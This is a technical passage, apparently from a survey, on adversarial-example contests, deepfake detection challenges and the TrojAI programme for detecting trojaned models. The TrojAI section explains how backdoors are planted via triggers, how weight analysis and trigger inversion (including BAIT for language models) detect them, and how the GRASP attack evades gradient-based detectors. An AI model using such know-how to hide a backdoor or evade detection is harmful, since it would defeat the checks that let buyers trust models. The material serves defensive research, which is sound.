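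The diverse-input attack has done better in direct comparisons. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on recent defences, reports a success rate of about 70% for it, against 43% for the ordinary many-step attack. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports a more demanding comparison on face recognition, a task that neither attack was designed for. In a matched run on 300 images, the diverse-input attack scored 75.1% and the momentum attack 60.2%. When the images went through the processing that a deployed system applies, the scores fell to 64.3% and 38.3%, widening the gap from 15 points to 26. The study attributes the diverse-input attack's smaller loss to its random rescaling, which had already exposed it to similar changes.

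In this case, the worst-case score predicted lasting usefulness better than the average score did. Random transformations lost the contest by half a point on average but won clearly in the worst case, and they later proved more useful than momentum alone. This is only one case, though, and the first two entries also used different source models.

### Momentum in AutoAttack

Researchers who test defences usually have the full model, so they need a strong white-box attack more than one that transfers between models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, because poorly chosen settings had made many weak defences look strong. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that use different measures of error. The third, FAB,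 is also a white-box attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs.

The two gradient attacks in the standard suite use momentum, but they add a quarter of the previous move to each new one, whereas the 2017 attack summed normalised gradients. Their more distinctive feature is an automatic step size. When progress stalls, the attack halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. On 43 defended models, using the standard measure of error, projected gradient descent with momentum and a well-chosen fixed step reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, while the automatic version reduced it to 54.0%. The suite therefore includes momentum as a minor ingredient, but not the attack that won the contest.

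Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence.

### A stricter contest in 2018

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) replaced the average score with an "all-or-nothing" rule. A defence got credit for an image only if it correctly classified every attacker's version of it. Let $c(a,k)$ be 1 if the defence correctly classifies attack $a$'s version of image $k$, and 0 otherwise. Then over $N$ images

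$$\text{all-or-nothing score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}c(a,k)\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}c(a,k)=\text{worst-case score}$$

The rule is stricter than the worst-case score because different attacks may succeed on different images. The contest also allowed changes of up to 32 per pixel value, twice the largest limit in 2017, and again kept the test images secret.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the method used in the winning entry. The entry scored 50.6% against 48 attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. In the team's own test with the five best attacks of 2017, that year's winning denoiser scored 0.04% under the new rule.

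### Training against the worst change

The foundation of the winning entry was adversarial training, which in symbols is the min-max problem

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\delta$ for the change to the image, $\epsilon$ for the limit on the change to any pixel and $\ell$ for the error. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by running an attack. Xie and colleagues ran 30 steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images, with $\epsilon = 16$, and then updated the weights once using only the attacked images. This multiplied the computation by about 30. Training one of their networks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

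The attack used during training has to be strong. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) compared classifiers of small images in ten categories that differed only in the number of attack steps used in training. Under a strong attack, the classifiers trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy, while the one trained with four steps had 45.9%. Training with sixteen steps added almost nothing. A classifier trained with too few steps can learn an error surface so jagged that short attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. The 2017 denoiser had a related weakness because its team trained it on a fixed set of attacked images that did not adapt to it.

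Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The team's plain ResNet-152, a standard image classifier with 152 layers, classified 78.9% of unaltered photographs correctly after normal training and 62.3% after adversarial training.

### Denoising inside the network

The team's own addition was a set of denoising blocks. In a network's middle layers, an attacker's changes appear as activity in parts of the picture where there is nothing relevant. A denoising block replaces the value $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

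$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j}w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

In the version that worked best, the weight $w$ depends on how well two positions match, and $C$ normalises the sum. Averaging can also erase useful detail, so the block passes the result through a small learned layer and adds that layer's output to the original values. The network can then learn how much denoising to apply.

The 2017 denoiser cleaned the pixels before they reached an unchanged classifier. In the 2018 design, the blocks and the classifier were trained together against attacks computed through both, so training already included attacks that used knowledge of the blocks.

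Most of the protection nonetheless came from adversarial training. Against the five best attacks of 2017, at a limit of 32 and under the all-or-nothing rule, the plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1%. Adding four blocks without denoising raised this to 44.1%, while adding four denoising blocks raised it to 46.4%. A network with denoising throughout, as in the contest entry, scored 49.5%. The plain network misclassified nearly 38% of unaltered images, so the five attacks together, at twice their original limit, lowered its accuracy by only about 19 points.

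### Targeted and untargeted white-box tests

Xie and colleagues also tested their networks against attackers with full access. They used projected gradient descent because they had found it stronger than the momentum attack in this setting. At a limit of 16, ResNet-152 with denoising kept 55.7% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 42.6% after 2,000. The contest entry, a different network called ResNeXt-101, kept 56.0% after 10 steps and 40.4% after 100.

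All of these attacks were targeted. For each image, the attacker picked a wrong category at random and pushed the classifier towards it. The team disclosed this choice, which followed earlier practice, but it makes the attacker's job harder. A random target for a photograph of a husky may be a digital clock, whereas an attacker who accepts any error can settle for another breed of dog. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as strictly more difficult than untargeted ones.

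Qin and colleagues ran the easier, untargeted attack on the published ResNet-152 networks and on versions they trained themselves for a limit of 4. The table gives the accuracy with and without denoising blocks.

| White-box attack on ResNet-152 | Limit | Adversarial training only | With denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 10 steps | 16 | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Targeted, 2,000 steps | 16 | 39.2% | 42.6% |
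| Untargeted, published networks | 16 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Untargeted, retrained networks | 4 | 39.7% | 38.9% |

Accuracy at the original limit fell from 42.6% to 7.5%, and the benefit of denoising almost disappeared. The untargeted tests used 1,000 images, so the remaining differences amount to 12 images in favour of denoising and 8 against it, too few to show which method is better.

The choice of target probably explains much of the fall, but not necessarily all of it, because Qin and colleagues also tuned their attack to be as damaging as possible. In the same re-test, a targeted attack produced its chosen label on 38% of the images, while the untargeted attack caused an error on 92.5%. The rival training method that Qin and colleagues were promoting did no better at this limit of 16, with 6.1% accuracy. They doubted that the limit was a fair test, because the attacked images seemed to contain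 parts of objects from other categories, which might make a person hesitate too.

The re-test doesn't overturn the contest result, because CAAD tested black-box attacks and the re-test used white-box attacks on a sister network. It does weaken the team's broader conclusion that denoising blocks make a network harder to fool even for attackers who can see them. Adversarial training did much better in the re-test. At a limit of 4, where white-box attacks had reduced the 2017 denoiser's accuracy to 0%, both retrained networks still classified nearly four in ten images correctly. Researchers have also kept developing the denoising idea. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) places it first in a line of add-on modules that clean up a network's internal features.

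### Robust accuracy on ImageNet and the standing leaderboard

Qin and colleagues reported 47.0% accuracy for their own method at a limit of 4 and presented it as the best ImageNet result against a strong, untargeted white-box attack. The same network classified 72.7% of unaltered images correctly. The 47.0% figure dates from 2019, before AutoAttack existed. A stronger test might lower it, and newer defences may have exceeded it, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's best classifiers.

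RobustBench, a public leaderboard that works like a contest without a closing date, now tracks such records. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 defences on it. For each defence, the leaderboard gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy. Unlike a contest's final ranking, the second figure can be revised when someone finds a more damaging attack.

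## Deepfake detection contests and unseen data

In the image-classifier contests, rival teams supplied the attacks. In a deepfake contest, the organisers supply the fakes, so the ranking depends on how well these represent the fakes a detector will later have to identify. The organisers of the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge tried to allow for this by taking half of the final test from the internet. The winner did well on new videos of the kind it had trained on, but on the internet videos it scored only slightly better than a model that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake. In three contests from 2025 and 2026, the leaders' scores fell on withheld data by between almost nothing and more than a quarter.

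### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook (now Meta) launched the contest on Kaggle in December 2019, with prizes totalling $1 million. By the end of March 2020, 2,114 teams had submitted 35,109 models.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook made the data. Facebook paid actors to appear in videos and let it swap their faces, then released 119,154 ten-second training clips, of which 100,000 were fakes. Most fakes came from autoencoders, the method behind popular face-swapping software. This type of autoencoder has one shared encoder, which captures features such as pose and lighting, and a separate decoder for each of two people. Encoding a frame of the first person and then running the result through the second person's decoder produces the second person's face in the first person's pose.

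The public leaderboard used 4,000 other clips of new actors, half of them fake. The organisers altered about 79% of these clips, for example by blurring them or overlaying text, and included fakes from StyleGAN, a generator absent from the training data.

A hidden set of 10,000 clips decided the winners. Half showed more new actors, with fakes made by the same methods as in training. The other half came from the internet and included genuine videos and deepfakes. The organisers also added new alterations, such as the dog masks and flower crowns of social media apps. The flower crown covers only part of the forehead but was the hardest overlay for the models, while the dog mask, which hides the nose and mouth, was among the easiest. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the organisers also chose some clips, including makeup tutorials and paintings, because they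 might confuse a detector.

Teams submitted their code without seeing the hidden clips. This set was designed to test detectors on unfamiliar material, so a detector that failed on the internet clips failed under the conditions the organisers had promised to test.

### How log loss rewards caution

For each clip $i$, a model gave a probability $p_i$ that the clip was fake. With $y_i=1$ for a fake and $y_i=0$ for a genuine clip, the ranking score was

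$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better. A model that always answers 50% scores $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ without looking at a single video.

Suppose a detector classifies 80% of clips correctly. If it gives every answer with 80% confidence, its log loss is 0.50. If it gives every answer with 99% confidence, each mistake has a loss of 4.6 and the average rises to 0.93, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. *Deepfakes Detection with Automatic Face Weighting* (2020), which describes a detector built on the contest data, warns that a method with good accuracy can have a very high log loss. About 40% of the scores on the hidden set were worse than 0.69.

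The rule also favours averaging. If $M$ models give the correct label the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_M$, then

$$-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}q_m\Big)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(-\ln q_m\big)$$

The average of several models' predictions never scores worse than the models' average score, and it scores better whenever the models disagree. The same holds for averaging predictions across the frames of a video. A team could therefore improve its rank by averaging models without detecting any more fakes.

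### What 82.56% and 65.18% measure

The best model on the public test set scored 82.56%. A different model, by Selim Seferbekov, won the contest with 65.18% on the hidden set, after ranking fourth on the public set. The next four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public set. Some press reports, such as Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its deepfake detection challenge*, wrongly attribute both scores to Seferbekov's model, which implies that a single detector lost 17 points.

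The organisers described the percentages as accuracy in Meta AI's account of the results, but as average precision on Facebook AI's dataset page for the contest. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine clips.

The organisers' paper contains neither percentage, but its results make average precision unlikely. The best models had an average precision of 0.753 on the internet clips alone and did much better on the actor clips, so 0.65 for the whole set would be strangely low. Another explanation fits the number exactly. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and

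$$e^{-0.42798}=0.6518$$

The 65.18% is therefore probably the log loss in another form, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct labels. Neither announcement explains it this way, but a match to four digits is unlikely to be a coincidence. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* reported that the winner judged 65% of clips correctly. If the figure is a geometric mean, it does not show this, and the winner's accuracy could have been considerably higher.

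The winner also may not have had the best score on the hidden set. A post on the fast.ai forum, *Kaggle DFDC Failure*, claims that Kaggle disqualified the top entry on that set under ambiguous rules.

### The winning detector

Seferbekov used one neural network to find the faces in a video and another, EfficientNet B7, to extract the features for classifying them. EfficientNet processes single images, so a detector built on it scores individual frames and then has to combine the scores, typically by averaging. During training, he erased structured parts of the faces. Because any single feature, such as the mouth, may be missing, a network trained this way has to learn to detect signs of forgery across the whole face.

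Other winners used similar methods. The third-placed team, NTechLab, combined several EfficientNets and trained them on blends of images. The fifth-placed team combined seven models, three of which analysed the video as a sequence. Meta AI considered ensembling useful for detecting deepfakes. It also noted that none of the top entries used forensic techniques, such as checking for a camera's characteristic sensor noise.

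After the contest, researchers at three universities found ways to trick the winning models into missing fakes and flagging genuine videos.

### A collapse on internet clips

Dolhansky and colleagues scored the five winners on each half of the hidden set. The table gives their log losses. Always answering 50% would give a log loss of 0.693.

| Winner | Public rank | Whole hidden set | New actor clips | Internet clips |
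|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

The winner beat the constant answer by 0.495 on the actor clips but by only 0.033 on the internet clips. NTechLab scored best of the five on the actor clips but did worse than the constant answer on the internet clips.

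These scores also suggest that the winner had not simply tuned its model to the public leaderboard. If 82.56% is also a restated log loss, the top score on that leaderboard was about 0.192. The winner scored 0.198 on the new actor clips, so it did almost as well on new videos of a familiar kind. Nearly all the drop in performance came from the clips that Facebook had not made. Biometric Update mentions a guess, made at the time, that genuine deepfakes differed in subtle ways from Facebook's.

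The order of the five winners deserves less attention because their totals were nearly equal. Seferbekov beat WM by less than 0.001. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that did well on the actor clips also tended to do well on the internet clips. Seferbekov was fourth of the five on the actor clips and first on the internet clips, but this is little evidence that the two skills conflict, because with totals this close, an entry that did better on one half almost had to do worse on the other.

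"The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset" concludes that a detector trained only on the contest data can generalise to real deepfakes. The AUC partly supports this, since the best models reached 0.734 on the internet clips, well above chance. The detectors could still tell many fakes from genuine videos, but their wrong predictions were far too confident, which log loss penalises and AUC does not.

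An AUC of 0.734 is nevertheless too low for searching a social network, where genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes. The organisers suggest correcting for this with a weighted precision,

$$wP=\frac{TP}{TP+\alpha\,FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of fakes flagged, $FP$ the number of genuine clips flagged, and $\alpha$ how many times rarer fakes are in use than in the test. When the winner's threshold was strict enough to catch only a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. With $\alpha=100$, that falls to 33%. At the threshold that caught 90% of the fakes, precision falls from 54% to about 1%. The organisers thought that fakes might make up less than one in a million real videos, which would call for a far larger $\alpha$.

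### Later fakes and unfamiliar voices

The internet clips in the 2020 test came from the same period as the training data, whereas *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collects deepfakes and genuine material that circulated in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower on its videos than on earlier benchmarks, 48% lower on its audio and 45% lower on its images. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new data did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

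The comparison shows that good scores on older collections were a poor guide to performance on newer fakes. It concerns leading detectors in general, so it gives no figure for Seferbekov's model. Also, a contest held in 2020 could not have included fakes made with 2024 software.

People are a useful comparison because they have not trained on any one dataset. Groh and colleagues (2022) found that human viewers and a machine detector were similarly accurate on deepfake videos, according to *Is this real?*, a later study of people and machines. Some of the videos showed well-known politicians, which may have affected the result.

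*Warning*, a study of how well people recognise fake speech, reports that automated detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of recording and 0.25 on unfamiliar ones. Human listeners scored about 0.74. An AUC of 0.25 means the detectors usually rated real recordings as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. They may have learned some feature that marked fakes in the training data but was more common in real speech elsewhere.

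### Silence in the ASVspoof contest

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) examined the logical access task of ASVspoof 2019, a contest on telling genuine speech from fake. It found that the duration of the silence at the beginning and end of recordings differed between real and fake speech. This duration alone gave a neural network considerable information about whether the speech was real, even though it has nothing to do with how the voice sounds.

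To find out whether detectors used this information, the researchers removed the silence and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake. Strong published models of several designs did worse on the trimmed recordings. The researchers suspected that earlier detectors had also classified speech mostly by the length of the silence.

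Trimming a recording also changes the input in a way the models were not trained on, which may explain some of the loss. The difference in durations is harder to dismiss because it exists in the data regardless of the model. The study tested models from the research literature, so it does not show how much any contest winner relied on silence. A detector that relied on silence would be easy to evade, because anyone can add silence to a fake recording or remove it. One remedy proposed in the study is to add recordings until the durations are balanced between real and fake speech.

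### Withheld generators in 2025 and 2026

Recent organisers have designed tests that reflect more of the differences between training data and real use. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on degraded face images that added new types of fake and new damage at each stage. The training images contained one face-swapping method and common problems such as blur and compression. The public test added two more methods and rarer damage such as salt-and-pepper noise. Teams received it only 24 hours before the deadline and could submit once. The organisers then ran the leading programs on a private test with another fake method and two further kinds of damage.

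The winner, ShallowReal, saw its AUC barely fall, from 0.922 on the public test to 0.917 on the private one. AntInternational had narrowly led the public test but fell from 0.923 to 0.869 and finished third. The largest fall among the seven teams that took the private test was 0.08. All the images came from the same collection of celebrity videos, so the test covered new fakes and new damage but not a new source of faces.

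The 2025 SAFE contest on synthetic video went further and released no data. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues explain in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that teams submitted programs without knowing which generators or real sources the organisers had used. The public leaderboard covered 6 of the 13 generators and about half of the 21 real sources, under anonymous labels, while the final ranking used all of them.

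The top five teams averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the public generators and 0.84 on the withheld ones. The leading team, from the University of Naples, fell from 0.98 to 0.89. Since no team had training data from the contest, the fall can only come from tuning to the leaderboard or from harder generators. The results suggest that harder generators explain most of it. The top five averaged 0.89 on both public and withheld real sources, and they scored 0.98 on one withheld generator, higher than on any public one. They did worst on unusual generators, such as a simulator whose output resembles computer graphics.

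In a second task, the organisers altered the videos in ways common online, such as compressing or resizing them. The Naples team's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The baseline, a detector trained on older generators, fell from 0.74 to 0.64, so the team kept almost all of its lead. Filming a screen with another camera did the most damage, cutting the top five's average from 0.88 to 0.62. Even on unaltered video, no detector was usable where false alarms had to stay below 1%.

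### From invented identity cards to real ones

The largest fall came in the 2025 contest on forged identity documents described in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, by Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues. Teams trained their detectors on invented cards that the organisers printed and then scanned or photographed. The test used more invented cards and 20,000 images of real documents, which a private company held and no team saw. Entries were scored by F1, which falls with both false alarms and misses, and the real documents counted for 70% of the total. Only 6 of the 26 teams beat the baseline, an existing forgery detector, TruFor.

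| Entry | Invented cards | Real documents | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (winner) | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode (second) | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| UAM-Biometrics (fourth) | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| TruFor baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight's lead over the baseline shrank from 18 points on the invented cards to 6 on the real documents. Some test cards had designs absent from training, but most entries did well on them, so new designs were a much easier test than real documents. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. F1 used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a detector can lose points when its scores shift, even if it still ranks forgeries correctly.

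Sunlight noticed that the organisers had saved genuine images of the invented cards at a JPEG quality of 95 and forged ones at 75, so a detector could have learned to recognise the compression level instead of the forgery. The team recompressed its training images at random qualities, which should have made this shortcut less useful.

UAM-Biometrics scored below the baseline on the invented cards and 13 points above it on the real documents. The team had retrained TruFor on the contest data, with a penalty for moving its internal features too far from those of the original network. If the organisers had counted only the real documents, UAM-Biometrics would have won and Sunlight would have come third.

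## The TrojAI programme's tests of trojan detectors on other rounds

In a trojan contest, as in a deepfake contest, the organisers make the examples that entrants have to detect. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a US government programme that ran more than two dozen rounds between 2020 and 2024. Its evaluators took detectors built for three of the image-classification rounds and tested each on the models from the other two. Detectors that did well on their own round mostly did poorly on the others. One team's later entries also did well on older rounds, but no entry did well on a round newer than its own.

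### Sequestered models and containers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes it as meant for organisations that receive a finished model from an outside supplier and have to decide whether to trust it, usually without seeing the training data. IARPA funded four research teams to build detectors, and outside teams could enter through a public leaderboard.

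The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the leaderboard. Over the whole programme, the evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered text, object detection, simulated agents, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the image rounds, the evaluators planted a trojan by adding a trigger to some training images and changing those images' labels.

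NIST divided each round's models into three sets. It released the training models with their labels, scored entries on a hidden test set, and kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. A team could submit about every 12 hours. Round 4, for example, had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that includes all the software a program needs. NIST ran the container on its own machines with no network connection, and for each test model the detector returned a probability that the model had a trojan. The teams did not receive the test models, which prevented people from solving the cases by hand.

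The evaluators struggled to make trojans that differed clearly from ordinary faults. A badly trained model may also misclassify one category consistently, and an adversarial patch behaves much like a trigger. The evaluators therefore tried to make their models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

NIST warned on the leaderboard's pages that a score describes a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality. A detector's failure on another round therefore doesn't contradict its original score, but it does mean the detector fell short of the programme's wider aim of producing detectors that work across datasets.

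### Looking for traces in the weights

One of the teams' two main methods was weight analysis, which examines a model's parameters without running the model. A developer starts with models already labelled clean or trojaned. For every layer, the developer computes summary numbers such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the standard deviation and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to recognise which combinations of these numbers go with trojans. To judge a new model, the detector computes the same numbers and passes them to that classifier. A simpler variant trains a linear classifier on the weights themselves.

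A group at the University of California San Diego explains why a trojan can leave such traces. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each category, and the category's score depends on how well an image's features match that row. Suppose a trigger sends any image to one target category. That category then has to accept the features of every kind of object, as long as the trigger is present, so its row tends to collect unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up each row,

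$$s_k=\sum_j W_{kj}$$

and applies a statistical test for a single outlier among the sums. The argument holds when the features cannot be negative, which is the case in most common image classifiers.

Weight analysis is fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley checked all the models of the first malware round in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. But its AUC was only 0.75 in the 2023 object-detection round and 0.72 in a later malware round. Large models are harder to check because an attacker can spread the trojan over many small changes. Weight analysis also depends on labelled models that resemble the suspect one, so it may well fail under distribution shift.

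### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the suspect model and searches for an input pattern that would set off a trojan. For an image classifier $f$, the search typically starts with a few clean images $x$ and a possible target category $t$. A mask $m$ determines which pixels to cover, and a pattern $p$ determines what to put there. The detector then looks for

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

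The first term is small when the patch makes the model label every image $t$, and the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large patches. The detector computes the gradient, changes the mask and pattern slightly, and repeats. A large enough patch will fool any classifier, but if a very small patch works for one category and not for the others, the model probably has a trojan.

The defender does not know the target category and has to try them all. Some trojans also work only on images of one category, so the search may have to cover every pair of categories. In the 2022 object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. A Purdue University-led group cut this to a few hundred seconds with a detector called ODSCAN, which drops unpromising candidates early.

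Small patches can also exist in clean models, because a strong natural feature of one category may change the label of an image from another. Purdue designed Ex-Ray to remove the false alarms these patches cause. It compares the features that a recovered patch changes inside the network with the features that ordinarily distinguish the two categories. If the two sets largely coincide, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural.

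Text needs a different search because a word cannot change by a small amount. PICCOLO, another Purdue detector, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the vocabulary and adjusts them using gradients. For large language models, the group built BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Given the first word of that output, a trojaned model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. BAIT therefore tries each item in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to its continuation.

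Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew. In the 2023 object-detection round, the inversion method ODSCAN reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for ICSI's weight analysis. But inversion needs much more computing time and usually assumes a small, consistent trigger. An adaptive attacker can also exploit its dependence on gradients. Researchers in the programme built an attack, GRASP, that changes how sharply the model responds near the trigger so that a gradient search is less likely to find it. They report that GRASP bypassed gradient-based detectors. The cross-round experiment tested distribution shift, not adaptive attack, since all its trojans came from NIST's existing rounds.

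### The score needed to beat a round

The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, the same measure as the log loss in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. A detector that always answers 50% scores about 0.69. NIST counted a round as beaten when a detector scored below 0.345, half the score for guessing. Reaching that threshold requires a geometric mean probability of about 71% for the correct answer across all models.

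As in the deepfake contest, the scoring penalised overconfidence. A detector that classifies 90% of the models correctly meets the round's target if it gives every answer with 90% confidence (a cross-entropy of 0.33), but misses it at 99% confidence (0.47). Teams soon learned to trim extreme probabilities and spent considerable time on such adjustments. In round 2, an entry from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, nine times that of guessing. NIST later made AUC the main measure for this reason.

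### Three rounds of image classifiers

The cross-round experiment used the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, which date from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. All three rounds involved image classification, so each round's detectors could at least read the models from the other two. Many entries had performed badly even on their own round. The table paraphrases Reese and colleagues' account of the results of the three teams they single out as successful. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers included the Purdue group, TrinitySRITrojAI was a team from the research institute SRI International, and ARM-UCSD combined the company ARM and the San Diego group.

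| Entries built for | Team | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Some success | Poor |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Some success | Some success |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Slightly better than ARM-UCSD | Slightly worse than ARM-UCSD | Slightly better than ARM-UCSD |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for several entries | Good | No entry did well |
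| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Not good | Not good | Good |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for some entries | Fair | Good |

ARM-UCSD lost its advantage most clearly, doing better than TrinitySRITrojAI on round 3 but worse on both other rounds. TrinitySRITrojAI's entries did not generalize better over time. Its round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on either earlier round.

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers was the exception. Its round 2 entries had little success on other rounds, but several of its round 3 entries also worked on round 2, and some of its round 4 entries did well on round 2 and passably on round 3. Reese and colleagues consider this broadening a success for the programme.

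Every good result outside a detector's own round was on an older round. Teams building round 4 detectors already had the labelled training models from rounds 2 and 3. They may have had more, since NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that NIST would also publish that round's test and holdout models. A detector that worked on round 2 in early 2021 was therefore handling a kind of model its designers could already study. This was still an achievement, because TrinitySRITrojAI had the same opportunity and its detectors did not work on round 2. But it is weaker evidence about new trojans, the kind a buyer of models has to worry about. No detector had more than some success on newer rounds.

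The choice of measure may make the failures look worse than they were. The evaluators reported this experiment in cross-entropy, which depends on how well probabilities are calibrated, and teams could calibrate their detectors only on the models they had. A detector might have ranked trojaned models above clean ones in a new round and still scored badly. The winners of the Deepfake Detection Challenge had a similar result on internet clips. Without AUCs for the cross-round runs, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from poor detection and how much from poor calibration.

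The methods stayed effective for longer than the individual programs. Purdue's best trigger-inversion entries had AUCs of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and each beat the 0.345 target. The group evidently kept up by revising its detector for each new set of models, even though its round 3 entries did not work in round 4 without changes. NIST later required official entries to include a way to retrain on a new set of similar models.

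### Two detectors that needed no retuning

Outside image classification, two teams in the programme report detectors that worked on newer models without adjustment. SRI built one for agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava. In the first version, the trigger was a change to the numbers making up the agent's view. In the second, the lava squares were placed at random and the trigger was a cross of lava that could occur naturally. SRI's detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the first version and 0.98 on the second.

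The detector measured how each part of the agent's view affected its choice of action. In clean agents, what the agent saw weighed strongly against stepping into lava. This influence was missing in the trojaned agents, even when no trigger was present. The detector therefore looked for damage to the agent's normal behaviour and did not need to know the trigger. This probably helped it work with a new trigger, although both versions had the same underlying goal and the same kind of sabotage.

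In the other case, Purdue's group developed BAIT on the first version of a language-model round and submitted it unchanged to the second, where it again had a perfect AUC of 1.00. The test set for that round had only 12 models, and in both cases the teams that built the detectors reported the results.

### Overfitting to training models, but not to the test set

The evaluators compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of round 4 to find out whether detectors had learned that round properly, since poor results on other rounds do not show this. A detector that has memorised the training models should score much higher on them than on the other two sets. If a team has instead exploited its leaderboard scores, its detector should score higher on the test set than on the holdout set.

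The first kind of overfitting was common. After a poor first attempt, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Its next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it beat the round. TrinitySRITrojAI's final entry also got worse on the training models and better on the hidden sets.

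Reese and colleagues found no sign of overfitting to the test set, since test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores. When NIST closed Round 1 in 2020, several teams had also met the success criterion on the holdout models, and the organisers concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set. However, holdout models come from the same process as test models, so a detector can pass this check and still fail on the next round.

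The evaluators tried stacking, in which another model learns to combine the outputs of several detectors, but the gains were less dependable than the scores of individual detectors in round 4, even on models of the same kind. Reese and colleagues report that stacked detectors did better on the test data but that their results on the holdout data varied. The combining model may have learned which detectors happened to be right about particular models.

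### Which trojans the detectors missed

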